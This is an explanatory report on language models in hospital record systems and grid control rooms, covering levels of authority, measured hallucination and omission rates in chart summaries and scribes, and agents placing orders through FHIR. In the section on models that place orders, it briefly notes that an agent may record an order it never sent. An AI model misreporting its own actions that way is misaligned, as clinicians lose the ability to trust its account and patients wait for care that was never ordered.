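# Large language models in hospital records and electricity grid operations: failure modes, access control and assurance

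## Hospital records, grid control rooms and the places language models occupy in them

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text, code or instructions to other software in response to a prompt. Hospitals have connected LLMs to patient record systems, where they summarise charts, write up consultations and prepare orders. Electricity grid operators have begun, more slowly, to try them on manuals, alarms and planning studies. In both settings, a general-purpose model is used alongside safety-critical software. The harm a mistake can do depends largely on what the surrounding software lets the model's output reach.

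### The hospital record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's software system for notes, results, orders and messages. A patient's chart holds diagnoses, allergies, current medicines, laboratory results, imaging reports and often hundreds of notes from earlier visits. The EHR also passes work between staff. When a doctor orders an antibiotic, the software checks the order against the allergy list, a pharmacist reviews it, and a nurse gives the dose and records it. When a doctor orders a laboratory test, the EHR sends the order to the laboratory's own system, and the result arrives in the doctor's inbox, next to messages that patients send through an online portal.

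Clinical notes move more slowly and last longer. Once a clinician has signed one, colleagues treat it as fact, billing staff derive charges from it, and the next clinician may copy parts of it into a new note, so a wrong sentence can remain in use for years.

Two American companies supply most of these systems. Healthcare Dive reported that Epic supplied more than 42% of acute-care hospitals and Oracle, which bought the EHR firm Cerner, nearly 23%. Epic's share had reached 43.7% by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

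Other software reads from and writes to an EHR mainly through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and interface for exchanging this data. FHIR divides the chart into small standard records, such as one laboratory result or one prescription, each with its own address. An outside program can request a patient's potassium results since March and receive them in the same layout from any hospital that follows the standard. If the hospital allows it, the program can also send a new record back. Usually the user logs in to the EHR, and the program receives a token that sets what it may read or write. A language model that connects to a chart uses interfaces that many other programs have long used. Epic counts 2,507 live apps on its interfaces.

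### The control room

Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment because the wires store almost no electricity. Control room operators keep that balance with two main tools. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, or NLR), describes both. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) collects measurements of voltage, power flow and circuit breaker position from substations and power plants every few seconds, and carries commands back to the equipment. The energy management system (EMS) uses those measurements to estimate the state of the grid, test what would happen if equipment failed, and support dispatch, the instructions that set how much each power plant produces.

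Estimation comes first because raw readings are never fully consistent. Meters drift, links drop out, and some points have no meter. The EMS searches for the set of voltages across the network that best fits the readings and obeys the power flow equations, and it discards readings that cannot be right. Choi and colleagues put the interval between solutions at five minutes.

Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. The program removes one element, such as a line, from its model of the grid, recalculates every flow, lists any overloads, then restores the element and moves on to the next. A grid has N-1 security when it can lose any single element without overloading the rest. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and now carry 60 each, both are within their limits, but the grid is insecure because losing either line would push 120 megawatts onto the other. Operators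 have to fix this before anything breaks. They can redispatch, which means asking some generators for more power and others for less, or switch lines in or out. If neither works, they deliberately cut off some customers, which is called load shedding.

SCADA, the EMS and the devices they command are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Utilities keep OT on networks separate from office IT, with few, guarded connections between them. An intruder with a stolen OT password could open a breaker, not just read documents. Control equipment also stays in service for decades, and utilities can't restart it every time a supplier issues a software update. Some of it executes any well-formed command without checking who sent it.

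Regulation reinforces the separation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid, and its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards make it hard to use a model that runs in a supplier's cloud. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a slide deck from NLR, states that CIP allows no cloud service at present. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says more cautiously that the definitions in the standards may need revision before protected systems can properly move to the cloud. Hospitals must comply with privacy law but face no comparable barrier to using the cloud, and several run their models on Microsoft's.

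### How far an error travels

This caution has a physical basis. A wrong dose or a missed allergy usually harms one patient, and a pharmacist or nurse often has time to catch the error first. When an overloaded line on a grid disconnects, its power moves at once to neighbouring lines and may overload them too, so one error can affect millions of people within minutes. ERCOT alone manages the supply of more than 27 million customers.

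Operators sometimes work close to that limit. During a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, in 2022, PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, directed the utility American Electric Power to shed load before the next failure, because the risk of cascading outages had risen. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, count 16 transmission outages and 10 contingencies in that event. PJM's tools and procedures are designed for one contingency and one constraint at a time. Advice from any software, including a language model, would have had to be right in a situation the procedures were not designed for.

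The contrast has a limit because thousands of hospitals run the same EHR, so one faulty update could repeat a small error in many charts.

### What the model does with a prompt, data and tools

An LLM takes in a prompt and produces a continuation one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probabilities it learned in training. Training gives it general knowledge of medicine or power engineering but no information about the patient who arrived an hour ago or the flows on the grid this morning, so the prompt has to supply that information. The surrounding software therefore searches the chart or the manual, picks passages that look relevant, and places them next to the user's question. If the search misses a passage, the model answers without it. Arnett, writing in the trade magazine *24×7*, describes how Boston Children's Hospital built its staff chatbot this way, connecting it to the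 intranet and internal document libraries so that an answer points staff back to the original document.

A tool call is a structured request from an LLM to other software, such as a database search, a power-flow program or an order form. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's last three potassium results. The model produces a short message with the name of a search function, the patient's identifier and the test. An ordinary program runs the search through FHIR and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. In grid operations, the call can go to a solver, which is conventional software that computes power flows or optimal dispatch from physical equations. The model still chooses what to calculate and how to describe the result. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task over several steps by calling other software and acting on the results.

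The model only outputs text, which a separate program may execute to change a patient's chart or operate a breaker. That program uses someone's credentials and may act with or without anyone's consent. The same model can therefore be nearly harmless or dangerous, depending on how it is connected.

### Five levels of authority

It is useful, then, to sort the uses by what the connection permits: look up, draft, recommend, act after approval, act alone.

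At the **look up** level, the model answers questions and changes nothing. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a hospital example, a plugin that reads notes, medicines, conditions and laboratory results through FHIR. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account, and the connection cannot write to the record, place orders or open a chart that the clinician could not open. Walter and colleagues describe a grid example, a chatbot that PJM staff built by loading PJM's manuals, tariff and operating agreement into Microsoft Copilot Studio. A group of employees put questions to it for several months. The documents were public, which kept sensitive grid data out of the experiment.

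With **draft** authority, the model writes something that a person edits and then sends or signs. Epic has a tool that drafts replies to patients using their messages and parts of their charts. Arnett reports an 11-month study of it with 61 clinicians at Stanford Medicine Children's Health. They used the draft for about 13% of messages in the paediatric clinics and 18% in obstetrics. The paediatric clinicians thought they saved about 1.2 minutes a message, and burnout did not change. For grid planning studies, NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a programme page from October 2026, describes agents under development that prepare model inputs, run simulations and summarise the findings, while human experts review the assumptions and approve the decisions.

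A model that can **recommend** proposes an option and leaves the decision to a person. In August 2026 Oracle (2026) added a function that analyses the conversation during a visit and suggests billing codes for the clinician to confirm. NREL's eGridGPT design would suggest actions to grid operators in the control room, with no means of carrying them out itself.

**Act after approval** means that the software prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. Oracle (2026) announced such a function in February 2026, in which its agent drafts orders from the conversation in the room. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* lists laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals, all subject to the physician's review and approval. For the grid, Kroposki's slide shows an alarm assistant that prompts the operator with yes-or-no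 questions about whether to restart a lost data link, re-run the power flow, and redispatch generation because frequency is falling. The slide illustrates a design and is not evidence that an operator has ever approved a redispatch this way on a live grid. It does show that an operator could approve an action with a single keystroke, without the reading that a clinician must do to edit a draft.

Few systems act alone, and the hospital examples are administrative. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, describes a tool for chest X-ray reports that picks out an incidental finding, enters it in the patient's record and can schedule the follow-up appointment. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) uses the phrase "autonomous agents" for software that handles inpatient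 pharmacy work and prepares charts for infusion patients at the hospital group Advocate Health. HLTH (2026) adds that the pharmacy agent reviews a patient's history and medicines. Neither account makes clear which steps go ahead without a pharmacist's sign-off, so the software may be less autonomous than the phrase suggests.

No grid operator is known to let a language model switch equipment by itself. Protection devices, an older form of automation, disconnect faulty equipment without waiting for human approval, following fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. The closest LLM example is a tool used far from the control room, NLR's INFRA-COMPASS, which automatically collects state and local ordinances on energy infrastructure and keeps links to the source documents so that people can verify them.

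### How far hospitals have gone

By late 2026 language models had become a normal part of electronic health record software. Epic's *Real results right now* (2026) reported that more than 85% of the company's customers used its AI in March. A hospital that has switched on one feature counts the same in that figure as one that uses dozens, so counts for particular functions are more informative. In August, Fierce Healthcare reported from Epic's annual meeting that more than 300 organisations used the model-written chart summaries and that Epic offered about 120 AI features in all.

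Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread fastest. Epic announced its own in August 2025. Seven organisations had it when it went live in February 2026, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). By about August the number had passed 60, according to MarketScale's *Epic is turning its EHR into an AI command center*, which cites Healthcare IT News. Epic's scribe also queues up orders based on the conversation, so a hospital that adopts it for the notes also gets order preparation.

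Oracle told investors that its equivalent had 274 customers in December 2025, according to *Oracle expands healthcare AI customer base* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company extended note drafting to emergency departments and inpatient wards in March (Oracle, 2026). It estimated that doctors had saved more than 200,000 hours as of February and more than 400,000 as of August. If Oracle used the same method for both estimates, use roughly doubled in half a year, but the figures are the vendor's own and don't measure errors. Independent products are also widely used. Advocate Health extended the scribe DAX Copilot to nearly 7,000 clinicians and planned for 12,000, according to *How a 69-hospital system approaches AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

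Some hospitals built their own systems. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, for example, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart in plain language. The paediatric hospitals that Arnett visited in early 2026 had been more conservative. Stanford Medicine Children's Health offered its chatbot mainly to non-clinical staff, who had used it about 350,000 times in a year and a half, mostly to polish or shorten text. Half of all conversations came from 5% of the users. Boston Children's chatbot had no live connection to the Epic record. Both hospitals were starting to move to a commercial product, OpenAI for Healthcare, in Boston Children's case because of the cost of keeping up on its own.

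Vendors are also moving up the levels. Epic plans for Penny, its billing assistant, to complete coding sessions and submit appeals independently within limits that each organisation sets. Its Agent Factory lets hospitals build agents without writing code; early adopters have it now, and general release is due in 2027. Landi (2026) reported on 21 October 2026, in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, that Epic's agents can now retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' software, outside the record system in which the hospital set them up.

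### eGridGPT and what followed it

In May 2024, Choi and colleagues proposed eGridGPT, which they presented as the first research effort to apply LLMs to decisions in the grid control room. They argued that operators have too much information to handle. NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, regional and company procedures added more, and an operator may need to find the right paragraph during an emergency. Kroposki later added that alarms can arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour.

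Most of the design's eleven steps exist to stop a bad suggestion before an operator acts on it. The operator types a question, and the model combines it with live data from SCADA, the state estimator and contingency analysis to generate candidate actions, which stay hidden from the operator at first. The system tests these on a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid, and keeps only the workable ones. Operators can add complications, such as a failed communication link, and the simulation runs again. Another filter removes any action that would cause serious disruption, such as by disconnecting a critical line. The operator then sees the remaining actions and decides what to do. To satisfy the CIP standards, the model has to be an open one, such as Llama 3 or Mistral, that a utility can run on its own machines.

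Everything here depends on the digital twin being accurate. If the twin has the wrong breaker positions, a dangerous action can pass the simulation, and the operator will see that it passed.

Choi and colleagues tested a more modest task, matching equipment names between the grid model that operators use and the one that planners use. The names often differ, and staff spend weeks matching them by hand. A small language model, Mistral 7B, produced a matching within a minute. To validate it, the team simulated one event twice, once with the converted planning model and once with the EMS's own data, and found very similar power flow on a major transmission path and similar frequency at one high-voltage point. This is encouraging for a clerical task, but one event cannot show how often Mistral 7B matched the wrong equipment elsewhere, and the trial did not test advice to operators. The team also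 proposed testing eGridGPT on the NERC exam that human operators have to pass, but published no score.

Since then the laboratory has concentrated on alarms. The assistant with the yes-or-no questions is called SEA-IT, for SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented its dashboard in June 2026. The tool is federally funded, and its model runs on the premises. Choi also listed obstacles to wider use: confidentiality agreements block access to the data needed to train a model, utilities have to justify new hardware to the regulators who set their rates, and extreme events are by nature absent from models' training data.

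Grid operators have mostly stayed at the lower levels. Walter and colleagues judged that PJM's chatbot for its manuals was imperfect but could greatly help staff productivity, though they gave no accuracy figure. PJM had also tried using older machine-learning methods to predict from outage tickets when new equipment would go live, but it went back to human judgment because each company's tickets needed different preparation. In August 2025, ERCOT listed LLMs only among potential uses, including advice on load shedding in emergencies, and was already using other machine learning for forecasting. The California Independent System Operator has gone further and deployed a language model for outage review.

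Research is moving towards giving automated systems more authority. Kroposki lists automation, "especially in emergency condition", among the functions of a future control room. Operators most need help in emergencies, when they also have the least time to check it.

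## False and missing statements in text written from patient records

Clinicians treat patients partly on what a language model writes, even when the model can only look things up or draft text and cannot order a drug. An unsupported claim is a statement that the source record either does not contain (a hallucination) or contradicts (an inaccuracy). For example, a summary might mention a procedure nobody performed, which is a hallucination, or give a laboratory value as 5.0 when the laboratory reported 3.5, which is an inaccuracy. An omission is a relevant fact that is missing from the text.

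### How a chart becomes a summary

Before writing an answer or summary, the software selects which parts of the record to use. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's chart summary tool at UC San Diego Health. The tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so a fact that only a nurse had written down could not appear in the summary. Stanford's ChatEHR leaves more of the choice to the user. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinician picks the data sources and a time range before asking anything. If she picks the last two years, the answer will omit a drug reaction from five years ago unless a note from those two years repeats it.

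Next, the selected text has to fit the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Developers measure this in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The San Diego tool had 8,192 tokens for input and output together, or about 6,000 words, and one physician complained that the limit had cut the summary down to two notes. The tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and newer models have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The largest patient timelines at Stanford still exceed that, at up to 20 million tokens, so ChatEHR splits a chart that is too long into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and combines the answers. If one chunk holds the note recording that a medicine was started and another holds the note recording that it was stopped, the combined answer can list the medicine as current.

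The model then generates the text, and it can make mistakes even when it has been given the right passage. When Stanford staff reviewed errors from ChatEHR's pilot by hand, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and vital signs, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrongly inferred care plans, such as a lung work-up that became a heart work-up. In San Diego, a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when a cardiologist had recorded it as severe. This difference can affect whether a patient is considered for a new valve.

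Date errors are a particular problem in surgery, where staff count days from the operation. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 case comparisons and gave the lowest mark for correctness 17 times. Fourteen of those marks were for cases with apparent errors in the postoperative day.

Prompt instructions help but do not reliably prevent false statements. ChatEHR's standing prompt tells the model to use only facts from the supplied notes, and the errors occurred anyway. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool used by a team in Taiwan, in which the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. It then took vital signs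 away from the model, and the software now displays the measurements directly. This seems the right solution for numbers, since an ordinary program can copy a temperature without any risk of inventing one.

Finally, the software displays the summary to the clinician. A summary of two notes can read as smoothly as a summary of two hundred, so she cannot tell how many were used unless the screen lists them. Shah and colleagues plan to link each extracted fact to its exact place in the chart. These links would make false statements easier to check, but a missing fact would have no link. If the clinician pastes the summary into a note and signs it, the next summary may draw on it as part of the record.

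### Counting errors one fact at a time

Researchers check a summary by splitting it into atomic facts, statements too small to be partly true, and comparing each one with the record. A single verdict of right or wrong on the whole summary is of little use to a hospital, because a page may contain sixty statements and only one mistake. The sentence "She came in on 3 May with pneumonia, received ceftriaxone for five days and went home on 9 May" contains five facts: the admission date, the diagnosis, the drug, the length of treatment and the discharge date. If the chart shows seven days of ceftriaxone, the record supports four of the five. The share of supported facts, here 80%, is called a FactScore.

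Checking by hand is slow, so hospitals increasingly have another model do the checking. In Stanford's version, a program cuts the summary and the chart into overlapping 500-character pieces. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the chart with the most similar meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether those chart pieces support every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece and explains its judgment in one or two sentences. A second prompt sorts the explanations of all the failures into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

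This procedure can overcount or undercount hallucinations. If the search fails to retrieve the passage that supports a true statement, the statement counts as a hallucination. The judging prompt also rejects any fact that can be inferred only with outside medical knowledge, so a sensible inference can count as an error. Because the pieces overlap, one mistake may be counted twice. Errors can also be missed, since a short explanation may name only two of three mistakes, and the judge may misread the same confusing sequence of dates that the first model misread. Shah and colleagues do not report how often their judge was wrong.

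The method would have two further gaps even if every judgment were correct. It passes claims copied accurately from a mistaken note, because it compares the summary only with the chart. It also cannot find omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. To count omissions, someone must first decide what the summary should have included, and an emergency physician and a family doctor would decide differently.

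### ChatEHR at Stanford

In January 2024, Stanford introduced SecureGPT, a web application that let staff use patient data with several commercial and open models inside the hospital's secure cloud. Staff had to copy and paste the chart into it, which was tedious and made long histories hard to summarise. ChatEHR removes that step by opening inside the EHR and assembling the patient's timeline itself. One part of the platform extracts the data, mostly through FHIR, though some records, such as those on transplants, have their own formats. Another part packs the data and the question together compactly, and a third picks a model based on their combined length.

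Staff use the platform through automations and a chat window. An automation runs a fixed prompt on fixed data, for example to find patients who could move to a lower-acuity site. In two early trials, usefulness depended heavily on the task. Physicians could use two-thirds of the automated summaries written before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, but only one-eighth of the automated shift summaries drafted for nurses were usable. Stanford now runs seven automations. In the chat window, a clinician can ask anything about one patient, so no test designed in advance can cover every question.

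The chat window started with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by the end of the pilot in June. On 9 September, Stanford opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, who first had to watch a training video that included instructions to verify the output. By the time Shah and colleagues wrote, 1,075 people had completed the training and become routine users.

Between 9 September and 1 December 2025, users held 16,427 conversations, in which the model produced 23,633 responses. The team sampled a tenth of the conversations, which contained 2,387 responses, 719 of them summaries. On average, each summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, or 2.33 unsupported claims in all. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the rest must have averaged at least 3.7. An earlier sample of 447 summaries from July was similar, averaging 2.49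 unsupported claims, with 44% of summaries having one or none. The small difference is weak evidence of improvement because the users had changed too.

About 30% of the 23,633 generations, or roughly 7,100, were summaries. At an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, they would have contained about 16,600 unsupported claims in twelve weeks at one institution. This estimate assumes that the sample was typical and that Gemini counted correctly. It excludes the other 70% of generations, mostly answers to questions about the chart, which the team did not score.

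Most of these claims may have harmed no one. Crediting a note to the wrong doctor often changes nothing, while the wrong kidney function can change a dose. Both count equally toward the 16,600. In the second prompt, Shah and colleagues asked Gemini to rate the worst harm each unedited summary could cause, from no harm to death, but they published no results from that scale. They also did not track how many errors clinicians corrected before acting, so the 16,600 includes any they caught.

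A smaller Stanford study gives some indication of severity. Eleven hospital physicians spent ten weeks using MedAgentBrief, which drafted a summary of each patient's stay every night with Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechTarget reported omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, with 88% rated as posing no harm. These figures are shares of summaries containing an error, so they can't be compared directly with ChatEHR's average number of errors per summary. Inaccuracies outnumbered hallucinations in both studies. This matters to anyone checking a draft, because a wrong value for a test the patient had looks more believable than a test that never took place.

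### Epic's inpatient summaries at Mount Sinai

Stanford built ChatEHR for its own use, but far more hospitals depend on summaries from their EHR vendor. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues examined one vendor product, Epic IP Insights, across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals in New York. Epic IP Insights appears to be the product that AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) calls Inpatient Insights, which Inova Health System also uses. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the preprint's main results.

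The team collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. On average, the tool had used 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Doctors often copy yesterday's inpatient note and change a few lines, so a small share of the notes can hold a much larger share of the facts. The 5.8% figure alone therefore doesn't justify Yesil Science's description of this as cherry-picking. But with so few notes used, the tool's selection rule decides most of what a reader will see, and a diagnosis that appears only in the unused notes cannot appear in the summary.

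The researchers counted false statements with a detector that split each summary into atomic content units. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations, an average of about seven per summary.

The 11.79% figure is uncertain because the errors being counted are rare, so even a detector that agrees with physicians 97% of the time could distort the rate substantially. The detector disagreed with the physicians on about nine of 295 units. If the same pattern held across the full set, the true rate would be nearer 9% were every disagreement a false alarm, and nearer 15% were every one a miss. A range of roughly one unit in eleven to one in seven is therefore fairer than the exact figure. This range still assumes that the five summaries were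 typical, and five are too few to show how the detector performs on unusual patients.

The two teams used different units, judges and definitions, on summaries of different lengths, so a count of seven flagged units a summary for Epic's tool, against 2.33 unsupported claims for Stanford's, does not prove that Epic's is three times worse. Hospitals that want to compare the products would need to run one detector on both products' summaries of the same charts.

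The preprint also reports a repeatability test, in which only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning. New notes arriving between the two runs could explain some of the difference. But two clinicians who read different versions may get different accounts of the same patient, even if neither version contains a false statement.

### What summaries leave out

In the San Diego test, ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times, hallucinated or wrong information five times, and the token limit, which Kahl and colleagues counted separately, 27 times. Not every omission came from a full context window. One summary did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had read said so. Another left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, although the patient's medicines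 had changed because of it. The physician wondered whether the model gave less weight to women's symptoms, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

These counts include only the errors physicians noticed, so they probably understate omissions most, since a reader has to know the chart to spot what is missing. The tool was also old by the time of publication. Kahl and colleagues attribute part of the problem to its single fixed prompt, which was used for both emergency and primary care physicians although they need different things from a chart.

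A later study at Stony Brook University supports that explanation. Researchers worked with clinicians to design a summarising method based on what the next doctor needs to know, and applied it to 60 hospital stays of one to three weeks. According to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*, reviewers found fewer omissions in the model's summaries than in those written by people. Both contained errors, with no statistically significant difference in severity.

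Model-written summaries should be judged against doctors' own, which also contain errors. In Williams and colleagues' *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians compared summaries of 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco, without knowing which came from a model. The physicians' summaries were as likely as the model's to contain hallucinations, according to *Researchers*, Healthcare Innovation's report on the study. The result was less favourable at NYU Langone, which tested a tool inside Epic. Attending physicians there flagged more inaccuracies in the drafts that began with AI, even though residents had edited them less, as Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes. The studies used different tools and patients, so they don't show whether models generally write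 better or worse summaries than doctors. Prompt design and the selection of notes seem to matter at least as much as whether a doctor or a model writes the summary.

### A hospital that runs its own model

Saint-Luc, the university hospital of the Université catholique de Louvain in Brussels, made the same design choices in a system it runs itself. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* describes how Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel connected the open model Qwen3-235B to the hospital's Epic system. The model runs on a $400,000 server on site, and patient data stays within the hospital's control.

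The selection rules are unusually explicit. Every prompt includes the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunisations, each with its recording date so the model has some basis for questioning old information. The software then adds up to 20 signed documents until it reaches 50,000 characters. It takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other hospitals in the regional network. Griot and colleagues justify this last rule by assuming that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to understand the patient's history. That assumption is reasonable when a careful doctor wrote the letter, but risky if another hospital's model drafted it and left something out, because the rest of the prompt may not supply the missing information.

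Clinicians at Saint-Luc used the system heavily. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, mostly to find information or prepare documentation. Stanford had a similar number of users and slightly more conversations in about half the time. The Saint-Luc study examined whether the system could run and whether people would use it. By design, it did not cover time savings or clinical outcomes. Heavy use is weak evidence of accuracy, because a fluent summary is as easy to use with an error as without one.

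### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe produces a note from a conversation instead of a chart. Software transcribes the speech, and a language model turns the transcript into a note, so a misheard drug name can enter during transcription. If the patient mentions a symptom for the first time, it will not be in the chart, and only the recording or transcript can confirm it. If the hospital deletes both, later reviewers cannot check the note against what was said.

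*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the most detailed error count for generated clinical notes, which comes from experiments by Asgari and colleagues. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-writing system. They found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. About one sentence in 150 therefore contained a hallucination of this more serious kind. At that rate, a clinician who signs 20 notes a day, each 30 sentences long, would see about four of them daily. The experiments tested versions of one system, so products in live clinics may do better or worse.

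Hospitals accept this risk mainly to save time, but the best large study found only a modest saving. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) studied 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 had adopted an AI scribe. They compared changes in adopters' time with changes among non-adopters over the same period, to remove trends that affected everyone. *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that they also saw about half a visit more each week.

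AI scribes did not significantly reduce after-hours work in the record, the part doctors complain about most. The study was observational, so doctors who adopted scribes may have differed from their colleagues in ways the method could not adjust for. It also did not assess the quality of the notes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026).

Earlier results were more favourable. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a multicentre study by Olson and colleagues in which after-hours documentation fell by 0.90 hours and burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. That study compared clinicians before and after they started using a scribe, so it cannot separate the software's effect from the novelty of a new tool or other changes that month. Griot and colleagues mention a simulation in which visits became 26% shorter, and a rollout to more than 7,000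 physicians at Kaiser Permanente that saved an estimated 15,700 hours. The Kaiser saving comes to a little over two hours per physician, or about one minute a visit.

Summaries have produced the same gap between impression and measurement. MedAgentBrief saved a statistically insignificant 2.9 minutes, but physicians reported much less burnout and, according to Stanford University (2026), perceived a larger reduction in effort than the measured time saving. Stanford estimated that ChatEHR's chat window is worth about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves ten minutes. Relief from tedious work has value even when it frees no time, but extra checking requires time. According to NEJM Clinician, the saving in the scribe study amounts to about two minutes per hour of clinical care. That is the saving after any checking the clinicians already did in the record, so spending two more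 minutes an hour comparing drafts with what the patient said would use it up.

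## Models that place orders and change the record

A false sentence in a summary can harm a patient only after someone reads it and acts on it. When an LLM can also write to the EHR, its mistakes can reach the pharmacy or the laboratory before anyone has checked them against the chart. The technical step from reading to writing is small. In FHIR, a program sends a GET request to read entries without changing the chart, and a POST request to create an entry, such as a prescription, a scan order, an appointment or a message to the patient.

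Letting a model place orders and change the record adds ways to fail that reading the record doesn't have. The server may reject a malformed request, so nothing happens. It may accept a well-formed request for the wrong drug, because it mainly checks the format of a request, not whether the patient needs the drug. The agent may also write in its note that it ordered a test when it never sent the request, and the next doctor will wait for a result that isn't coming.

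### One order, from search to note

MedAgentBench, published in 2025, tests agents on 300 tasks in a simulated EHR with a FHIR interface. One of its ten task types is routine work for a doctor, but an agent can make a mistake at any step. The agent must check a patient's latest potassium level, order replacement potassium if the level is low, and order a blood test for 8 a.m. the next day. The dose is 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 should get 30.

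The agent starts by searching for the potassium result. An empty reply could mean that the laboratory never ran the test or that the agent searched in the wrong place, and the reply looks the same in both cases. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this step by itself, with 2,931 questions about real, de-identified hospital patients. A patient's record averaged about 9,000 entries, or roughly 3 million tokens, so the agents had to choose what to retrieve. The best agent, which could search repeatedly and write small programs to process what it found, answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. The same model answered 20% correctly without the programs.

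Some agents searched the wrong part of the record or used the wrong code. One agent, asked how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening), searched the procedures, found nothing and answered 0. The hospital keeps those measurements under observations, and the right answer was 68. Another agent searched for a breathing rate under its international code, but the hospital used its own code, so the agent reported that there was no such measurement.

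Agents also misread fields in entries they had correctly retrieved. One agent had all 77 of a patient's prescriptions and had to count those for famotidine, a stomach medicine, during the last hospital stay. It counted none when there was one, because it looked for the drug's name in a field that this hospital leaves empty. Each prescription linked to a separate entry that held the name. However, an agent cannot simply distrust every empty result, because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions was empty.

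The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and training has since improved the result. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a small open model trained on this kind of task scored 77% on 424 of the questions. The training taught the model how one server stores its data. Hospitals fill in FHIR fields differently, so another hospital might have to repeat the training on its own records.

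An agent that only answers questions would give the doctor a wrong count of famotidine prescriptions, but an agent with write access could also act on that count. In another test task, the agent checks that every patient on an opioid also has a prescription for naloxone, the overdose antidote, and orders naloxone if it is missing. If the agent misread naloxone entries the way the other agent misread famotidine entries, it would order naloxone again for patients who already had a prescription.

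An agent can also make mistakes after finding the right data. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues describe an agent that found a normal potassium level and still ordered a blood test for the next morning. It had read the instruction to pair potassium with a follow-up test as applying to every patient, not only those with low potassium. In earlier attempts, the agent had also ordered the potassium itself whatever the level, a more serious error because too much potassium can stop the heart. Chen and colleagues concede that the instruction is ambiguous enough that a person might also misread the part about the blood test.

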